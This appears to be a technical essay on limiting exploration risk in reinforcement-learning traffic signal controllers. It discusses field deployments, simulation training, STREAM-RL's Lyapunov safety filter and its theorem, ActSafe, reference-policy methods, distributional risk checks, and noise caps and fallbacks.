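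Other live systems use a model to search for good signal timings. A controller installed in August 2025 at a busy intersection in San Anselmo, California, simulates traffic up to ten times per second and selects from a set of allowable signal plans, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). A system in Beijing's Haidian district generates about 200 candidate timings in 50 seconds and lengthens greens by 1 to 15 seconds when an intersection is congested, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). Those changes are about as large as the noise on the detour morning, but the system chooses the direction that should shorten the queue.

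Cities run experiments on live roads by alternating between whole controllers. According to Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity ran one such comparison, an A/B test, at a junction in Manchester from 7 am to 7 pm without continuous human monitoring, after tuning automatic alerts. Zou and colleagues alternated weekly between their model and human operators for six weeks. During weekday evening peaks, the average queue was 31.3 with the model and 34.5 with the operators. Each method ran for only three weeks and they reported no margin of error, so ordinary variation in traffic could account for some of the difference.

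An A/B test can also provide some of the data that exploration would gather, because two controllers often give the same queue green lights of different lengths. Neither controller shortens a green at random, and engineers can check both in advance. But the data cover only timings that one of the two controllers would choose.

The gains from these deployments depend heavily on the previous signal control. VivaCity reports that journeys through one junction averaged 43 seconds with its controller and 55 seconds with the previous system. In Cambridge, its controller only matched the journey times of a recently recalibrated version of MOVA, an established British adaptive system, according to a company statement published by Connecting Cambridgeshire. Henry Liu's signal-timing tool cut stops by as much as 30 per cent in Birmingham, Michigan, but he told Scientific American in *Can Google Make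 Stoplights Smarter?* that such figures all depend on the baseline, which in that case was a set of outdated fixed plans. A city with outdated plans can therefore improve its signals considerably before it needs any exploration on the street.

### How far simulation removes the need

Huang, Chen and colleagues state that safety and cost rule out training on real roads. They put the variety into the simulator instead. At the start of each episode, their program randomly changed the shares of vehicles that turn left, turn right or go straight. For a movement with share r, the new share is

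r′ = r(1 + ε) / Σ r(1 + ε)

where ε is a separate random number for each movement, and the sum over all movements makes the shares add up to one.

All the controllers were trained on peak traffic and also tested off-peak. In the off-peak tests, travel time averaged 130 seconds with a controller trained on constant shares, slightly worse than the fixed plan's 129. Varying the shares in training reduced the average to 124 seconds, a small gain that required no experiments on drivers.

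The simulated traffic also has to resemble traffic on the local streets. Zou and colleagues tested Advanced-CoLight, an earlier learned controller, on traffic from the Chinese city of Jinan. Average travel time was 347 seconds when the controller had trained on an artificial grid and 247 seconds when it had trained on the Jinan data, compared with 274 seconds for MaxPressure. These figures need an independent check, because the controller's two results on the five datasets differ by exactly 100, 110, 100, 200 and 200 seconds, to the hundredth of a second. Separate simulation runs would be very unlikely to produce such round differences. The emergency-vehicle results come from the same paper and deserve similar caution.

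Even a simulator built from local data covers only the conditions its designers include. Alsaqabi's controller kept its advantage when demand rose or fell by 15 per cent, but the detour in the example above raises demand by 27 per cent. *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, AlphaGalileo's summary of another simulation study, lists the steps still needed before such a controller is used in the field, including calibration with local detector and incident data and validation under real disturbances with human oversight.

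Ordinary monitoring can supply part of that calibration. If snow lowers the discharge rate from 0.5 to 0.4 vehicles per second, an approach that needed 22 seconds of green now needs 27.5. A detector at the stop line can measure the new rate whenever a queue is moving, without changing the signals, and engineers can then correct the simulator. Detectors cannot show how drivers would respond to timings that nobody has tried, so the controller has to rely on the simulator's assumptions or test those timings on the street.

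## Ways to limit the perturbation

Even within legal green-time limits, a busy approach can get too little green for 15 minutes. A controller can restrain its exploration further by checking each action, by choosing only among policies it has reason to consider safe, or by reducing the noise when a mistake would do more harm. Each restraint removes some of the data that exploration was meant to collect.

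### STREAM-RL's safety filter

STREAM-RL checks actions with a Lyapunov function, which gives every traffic state a score. The score is never negative and rises as traffic moves away from safe operation:

L(s) = ‖f(s)‖² + η‖s − s_safe‖²_Q

Here f is a neural network, s_safe is the uncongested state, Q contains learned weights for the parts of the state, and η sets the importance of the second term. The filter predicts the next state s′ with the average of the five world models and accepts the action if

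L(s′) − L(s) ≤ −κd_C(s) + δ

where d_C is the total amount by which the current state exceeds the limits on queues, waits and throughput. When traffic is within the limits, the score may rise by at most δ. When it is well outside them, the score has to fall, and κ sets how fast.

In one example, the score is (x/50)² for a queue of x vehicles, the limit is 50 vehicles, κ is 0.01 and δ is 0.02. A queue of 60 has a score of 1.44 and exceeds the limit by 10, so the next score may be at most 1.36, equivalent to a queue of 58.3 vehicles. If the world model predicts 60 vehicles after the planned 30-second green, and half a vehicle fewer for each extra second, the green must last at least 33.4 seconds.

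When an action fails, the filter calculates which small change would most reduce the predicted score and violation. It moves the action in that direction, clips it to the permitted range and repeats this a fixed number of times. The pseudocode does not check the result again, so the controller may apply an action that still fails.

The filter also ignores disagreement between the world models. If they predict queues of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 54 vehicles, the average of 42 is below the limit, although one model predicts a violation.

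### What the theorem guarantees

The filter depends on accurate predictions. Chandra and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and the actual next state, relative to the size of the actual state, and found an average error of 0.074. Their theorem requires an error below

ε* = (δ + κd̄_C) / (L̄(1 + J̄))

where d̄_C is the average violation under the trained policy. L̄ limits how much the score can change per unit of change in the state, and J̄ limits how much the world model's prediction can change per unit of change in its input. With L̄ at 2.41 and J̄ at 1.23, the threshold is 0.089, so the measured error passes. The theorem then promises a long-run average violation of at most δ/κ, which is 2 vehicles in the example above.

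The proof does not fully support this guarantee. It divides the threshold by the average size of the state, but the published formula leaves out this division. If that size were 2, the threshold would be 0.045 and the measured error would exceed it. The proof also appears to have a sign error. For the score to fall, the effect of the model error must be smaller than κd_C − δ, but the proof allows κd̄_C + δ. Finally, a squared distance gets steeper further from the safe state, so a fixed L̄ of 2.41 can hold only over a limited range, and severe congestion is most likely to fall outside it.

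A weaker guarantee avoids these problems. Let e be the average amount by which the actual change in the score exceeds the predicted change. If every applied action passes the check, adding up the changes over T decisions gives

average d_C ≤ (δ + e)/κ + L(s₀)/(κT)

because the score can't fall below zero. The last term disappears over time. An engineer can measure e directly, without knowing L̄ or J̄. In the example, an e of 0.03 raises the limit on the average violation from 2 vehicles to 5.

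### How much the constraint helped

Chandra and colleagues compared the filter with no constraint and with two softer versions, which presumably penalise failed checks during training instead of correcting the action:

| Constraint | Reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 71.4% |
| Soft, weight 0.1 | 15.8 | 85.3% |
| Soft, weight 1 | 15.4 | 91.2% |
| Hard (the filter) | 15.1 | 95.2% |

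The reward differences are smaller than the margin of error, but the improvement in safety is too large to be due to chance. The stronger soft constraint achieved about five sixths of that improvement, so most of the safety benefit may be available without changing any action on the street.

The full system also did better than other controllers:

| Controller | Reward | Episodes without a violation |
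|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | −12.4 | 72% |
| PPO | 12.8 | 69% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 10.1 | 79% |
| CPO | 8.4 | 82% |
| LAMBDA | 11.3 | 86% |
| STREAM-RL | 15.1 | 95.2% |

SAC-Lagrangian and CPO limit the average cost of violations, and LAMBDA does so using a world model. STREAM-RL's lead over LAMBDA may come mainly from the information in its state. Without forecast uncertainty in its state, STREAM-RL scored 11.8 and avoided violations in 88 per cent of episodes, close to LAMBDA's results. Chandra and colleagues don't say whether the other controllers received the forecasts, or whether exploration noise was on when they counted violations.

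### Noise before or after the filter

The filter's pseudocode checks the action without noise, but the outline of the training procedure lists exploration before filtering. The order matters because the theorem has no term for exploration noise.

The published constants give a limit on the effect of noise added after the filter. Moving an approved action by βσ̄ε changes the predicted state by at most J̄ times the length of the move, and the score by at most L̄ times the change in the state:

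change in score ≤ 2.41 × 1.23 × βσ̄‖ε‖ ≈ 3βσ̄‖ε‖

Chandra and colleagues do not give this bound. The bound assumes that J̄ covers changes in both the action and the state, that L̄ holds for every state the noise can lead to, and that the action has the same scale as the world model's input. Any error in the world model adds to the bound.

Suppose the action consists of 16 green times between 15 and 60 seconds, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Noise of 2 seconds can typically change the score by up to 1.1, and noise of 8 seconds by up to 4.2. The published threshold allows a total score error of 0.48, and the measured model error already accounts for 0.40. The remaining 0.08 allows only about 0.15 seconds of noise.

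This is a worst case. The average effect should be much smaller, because noise lowers the score about as often as it raises it. But noise is most likely to undo the filter's correction when an action only just passes. In the earlier example, the filter lengthened the green to 33.4 seconds, the shortest that passes, so any symmetric noise added afterwards makes the green too short half the time.

Applying the filter last prevents this but changes the data. With 8 seconds of noise around a plan of 33.4 seconds, an exact filter would raise every shorter green to 33.4, so the records would contain no shorter greens for that queue. The average green would rise by 3.2 seconds and the standard deviation would fall to 4.7, which leaves about a third of the information about b, the effect of a second of green.

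The program then has to record both the requested green time and the green time drivers received. PPO can compute its likelihoods from the requested green and treat the filter as part of the signal equipment, as with clipping. The world models have to learn from the green drivers received, or they will associate its effects with the wrong duration.

Preventing violations can make a filter less accurate. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, prove that safer policies produce fewer examples of violations, which makes it harder to estimate where violations begin. In traffic, the missing examples would include spillback. Simulated violations and records of past congestion can supply some of these examples without causing new violations on the road.

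### Exploring only with policies judged safe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, point out that a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad, because it corrects actions without regard to what they would teach. Their method chooses whole policies that are both informative and safe. It extends OpAx, the directed exploration method described earlier, and repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model that gives a prediction and an epistemic uncertainty for every state and action. Any system that stays within a set multiple of that uncertainty counts as plausible.
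2. Calculate each policy's expected cost in the worst plausible system. The policy qualifies if this cost is within the limit.
3. Run the qualifying policy that should visit the most uncertain states and actions.
4. Add the new data to the model. As the uncertainty shrinks, the worst case improves and more policies qualify.

After a fixed number of episodes, the method stops seeking uncertainty and maximises reward under the same safety limit.

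In the earlier example, one of the five models predicts a queue of 54 vehicles, which would rule out the policy. The controller would try milder changes first, and the policy would qualify if these narrowed the predictions to between 39 and 44 vehicles. Epistemic uncertainty thus makes a policy both more attractive and harder to approve, whereas in equation 82 it only increases the noise.

A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the method also finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by gradually expanding the set of policies it has verified as safe. It may never reach a better policy if every path to that policy passes through others it can't verify as safe.

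The theorem requires at least one safe policy at the start. In traffic this could be the existing timing plan, if it meets the limit. The fixed plan in STREAM-RL's tests broke a constraint in 42 per cent of episodes, so a city might have to begin with a looser limit. The theorem also relies on the assumption that a small change in the state or action never has a large effect. Spillback makes this assumption doubtful, because a few more vehicles can suddenly block an intersection.

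The theory gives little idea of how long exploration would take in practice. The number of episodes it requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

The experiments are more encouraging. On two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without breaking a constraint. OpAx broke constraints, and so did a version of ActSafe that planned with the model's average prediction. STREAM-RL's filter uses its world models in the same way. The safe version of ActSafe ended with a lower reward because of its caution.

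ActSafe was also tested on robots that navigate by camera, using an ensemble of neural networks. It broke the constraints much less often than the other methods and scored slightly below LAMBDA. But the networks first trained on 200,000 steps without any safety penalty. At one decision every 15 minutes, that is almost six years of traffic, so a signal controller would need to do this initial training in simulation or with existing records.

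In another test, the robot had to swing up the pole and was rewarded only for success. A controller that explored by acting uniformly at random did not learn a good enough model, even though it could ignore the constraints. This shows that accepting more risk does not guarantee more useful data, although random noise around a competent policy may do better.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that pessimism can be a problem at the start, when the model is so uncertain that no policy qualifies as safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) therefore start with a conservative policy derived from a simulator or limited data. Their controller explores optimistically and returns to the conservative policy when safety requires it. They bound its cumulative regret and prove that it remains safe throughout learning.

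*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks the constraints on a finite sample of plausible systems, which is easier than searching for the worst one. It also replaces the reward for exploration with a constraint on epistemic uncertainty. The method explored safely in simulation and on real robots, and it works with ensembles like STREAM-RL's.

### A reference timing policy

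Lu, Hegyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reference RL*, designed a way to limit exploration when training signal controllers on real streets. At the start of each phase, the learned policy proposes a random green time. A separate neural network estimates the future reward of this green time and of the one a trusted timing policy would choose. If the proposal has the lower estimated reward, the controller draws another. After ten failed resamples, it uses the trusted policy's green time.

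They tested the method in the simulator SUMO with three trusted policies: a fixed plan, Webster's method, which calculates timings from recent traffic volumes, and BackPressure, which favours directions where traffic has built up. The table gives vehicle-hours of waiting per simulated hour on a network of seven signals in Yangzhou, China:

| Controller | First 20 hours of training | After training |
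|---|---|---|
| No reference | 678 | 286 |
| Fixed plan as reference | 518 | 248 |
| Webster's method as reference | 500 | 239 |
| BackPressure as reference | 412 | 241 |
| BackPressure in control at first | 322 | 247 |

The BackPressure reference cut early waiting by 39 per cent, but waiting was still 28 per cent higher than in the last row, where BackPressure made nearly all the early decisions. The method offers no guarantee, because the network that compares the two greens starts with random values and can choose a bad one.

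The learned controller took about 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous operation, to match BackPressure. It needed only about 20 hours to match the fixed plan, which was an easier benchmark. A city with good signals would therefore have to accept worse traffic for longer before learning improved on them.

Training the comparison network on old records can help. On a simulated corridor with three signals, this cut waiting in the first ten hours by 9 per cent when the reference was BackPressure, but raised it by 5 per cent when the reference was the fixed plan, whose records contain no data on other green times.

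Using the fixed plan as the reference also narrowed the range of traffic that the controller experienced. The controller mostly avoided the long queues and waits that were common without the reference, which is good for drivers but provides less data about congestion. Rejecting greens by their estimated value can also preserve a mistake, because a green that wrongly looks worse gets no further trials, as in the first side-street example.

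### Responding to uncertainty with caution

Some methods respond to uncertainty in the opposite way to equation 82. One example is the penalty on forecast uncertainty in STREAM-RL's own reward, which in full is

r = r_traffic + λ_p(p_after − p_before) − λ_σσ̄ − λ_C d_C

where r_traffic covers throughput, queues and delay, the p-value term rewards the controller for resolving an anomaly, and the last term penalises constraint violations.

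The penalty on σ̄ can only train the policy to avoid actions that lead to uncertain conditions later; it does not reduce the noise in the current decision. If σ̄ rises mainly with traffic volume, the penalty acts as an extra one on congestion. If σ̄ reflects missing data, the penalty discourages the controller from visiting the states where it has most to learn, while equation 82 adds more noise in those states. The penalty and the added noise could work together if the aim is to avoid unfamiliar traffic but learn quickly when it occurs. Chandra and colleagues did not test the penalty on its own, so its effect is unknown.

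In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (CVPR, 2026), Uddin, Raza and colleagues make a simulated car act less randomly when it is uncertain. Their method combines aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from unclear observations, with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between several estimates of future reward. When the total rises, training rewards the policy less for entropy, the randomness of its actions. The car therefore drives more cautiously in fog or in unfamiliar situations.

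| Version | Collisions per 1,000 km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6 | 214.3 |
| Randomness does not depend on uncertainty | 8 | 206.7 |
| No ensemble for epistemic uncertainty | 9 | 208.1 |

The differences favour caution, but without a margin of error, a difference of two or three collisions per 1,000 km may be due to chance. Varying the initial strength of the entropy reward changed the collision rate by up to 1 per 1,000 km.

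In another driving method, described in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), simulated vehicles do the opposite and seek out interactions in which the driving policy is uncertain. The resulting policy transferred better to recorded real traffic than one trained with undirected randomness. The two methods differ in many ways, but the results are compatible with seeking uncertainty in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody, and being more careful in operation.

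A controller that has to explore on the street can use epistemic uncertainty about the effect of green time to judge how useful an experiment would be, and total uncertainty about traffic, including random (aleatoric) variation, to judge how much room there is for a mistake. Recent driving methods already use separate estimates for safety. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses both kinds to adjust how strictly a safety filter applies its constraints, and *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests aleatoric uncertainty as a guard after training.

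For a traffic signal, a possible rule is

noise = min(β · σ_epi, (planned green − cautious need) / 2)

where σ_epi is the world models' disagreement about the effect of a longer or shorter green. The cautious need is a green that should be long enough in, say, 95 per cent of cycles. It rises when demand is high, random or poorly known. Dividing the spare green by two keeps the chance that noise uses all of it at about 2 per cent. The table assumes a planned green of 30 seconds and a β of 10 seconds per unit:

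| Situation | σ_epi | Cautious need | Equation 82 with σ_epi | Noise under the combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar traffic, mid-morning | 0.2 | 22 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Familiar traffic, rush hour | 0.2 | 28 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| New detour, mid-morning | 0.8 | 22 s | 8 s | 4 s |
| New detour, rush hour | 0.8 | 28 s | 8 s | 1 s |

The controller explores most on the new detour in mid-morning, when it has much to learn and can recover from a mistake. It explores less at rush hour, so it learns slowly about the detour under those conditions. The rule also has to check the spare green on the crossing road, because a positive perturbation takes green time from that road. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on traffic signals.

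### Why a limit on the average can miss rare events

CPO's limit on the average cost per episode can allow rare failures, as can STREAM-RL's limits on average queues and waits. Suppose the cost is the number of minutes per day in which a queue blocks an intersection, and the limit is an average of 25. A policy that causes no blocking on 19 days and 400 minutes on the twentieth averages 20 minutes, so it satisfies the limit. Noise that is usually harmless but occasionally causes spillback would produce this pattern.

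*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole distribution of costs instead. It divides each episode's cost by the limit, counts anything above 1 as 1, and compares the results with a reference distribution. The reference specifies how many episodes may have no cost, how many may exceed the limit, and how the rest should be spread in between. With a reference that allows violations on 1 per cent of days, the check would flag the policy in the example, which has them on 5 per cent.

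The comparison gives a single number,

U = R + λD

where R is the risk under the reference distribution, D measures how far the observed costs deviate from it, and λ sets how heavily a deviation counts. The measure ignores harmless deviations such as fewer violations than the reference allows. If U is within a set budget, the next training update improves the reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces the cost.

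Chemingui and colleagues proved that the risk stays within the budget with high probability if λ is large enough relative to the size of each policy update. They tested the method on simulated robots, with CPO as the underlying learning algorithm:

| Task | Episodes within the limit: CPO | Episodes within the limit: SteinGate | Reward in those episodes: CPO | Reward in those episodes: SteinGate |
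|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26% | 99% | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Point robot, circle | 78% | 99% | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Car, reach goals | 26% | 99.8% | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| Car, circle | 58% | 99.7% | 18.2 | 16.8 |

The figures cover the last fifth of training. Improving safety reduced reward by almost half on the two goal tasks and by little on the others. CPO sometimes exceeds its own limit on average cost, so the safety gains do not come only from detecting rare events. The method in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which models the largest costs directly, was about as safe as SteinGate but earned less than half as much reward on the goal tasks.

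Like STREAM-RL's violation count, SteinGate measures how often violations happen but not how bad they are. A traffic controller could run a second check with a higher limit, such as 200 minutes, and allow almost no days above it.

Any such check also needs enough episodes. Chemingui and colleagues used as few as 8 per update. If a severe failure occurs on 5 per cent of days, a sample of 8 days will include no failures two thirds of the time. If it occurs on 1 per cent of days, an engineer needs about 300 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Engineers therefore have to look for rare failures in a simulator first and can't rely on a few weeks without a failure on the street.

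### Caps, floors and fallbacks

The simplest restraint is a cap on the noise, such as min(βσ̄, 3 seconds). It requires no world model and also protects against a faulty detector or a calibration that suddenly raises σ̄. The next table gives the chance that noise makes a planned green of 30 seconds too short on the detour:

| Green needed | 8 s of noise | Noise capped at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 16% | 0.4% |
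| 28 s | 40% | 25% |

The cap almost removes the risk on the approach with spare green, but the busy approach still gets too little green in a quarter of decisions. The cap also slows learning, because estimating b equally well takes about seven times as many cycles with 3 seconds of noise as with 8 seconds.

When the standard deviation is at its cap of 3 seconds, about one draw in twenty will still change the green time by more than 6 seconds. Redrawing those values makes 6 seconds a firm limit and reduces the actual standard deviation only to 2.6 seconds.

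A floor keeps some noise when σ̄ is low. It stabilises PPO's gradients and provides data when the forecaster is confident but wrong, which may happen during an unfamiliar detour. In the earlier queue example, a floor of 1 second raises the average cost by 2 per cent. The floor should not override a safety limit, and it should drop to zero once the controller stops learning.

Time-of-day limits can switch the noise off during rush hour. They are easy to check and to explain to the public, but they prevent the controller from exploring in the heaviest traffic. They also don't respond to a crash at eleven in the morning. A limit based on the measured spare green would cover both cases if the detectors work.

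An automatic fallback returns control to the existing timing plan when a queue, a wait or a detector reading crosses a threshold. It has to check every cycle, because STREAM-RL's next decision can be 15 minutes away. In the earlier example of an approach that needs 28 seconds of green but receives 18, the queue grows by 5 vehicles per lane each cycle. A fallback that restores the 30-second green once the queue has grown by 15 vehicles per lane ends the perturbation after three cycles instead of ten, and cuts the total extra waiting from about 38 vehicle-hours per lane to about 3.

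The threshold for resuming exploration should be well below the one that stops it, or the controller will switch back and forth while the queue is still clearing. The fallback should also take over when forecasts stop arriving or σ̄ leaves the range seen during calibration. The fallback can't undo spillback that has already begun, so it has to start while the road still has room for the vehicles that will arrive before the longer green takes effect.
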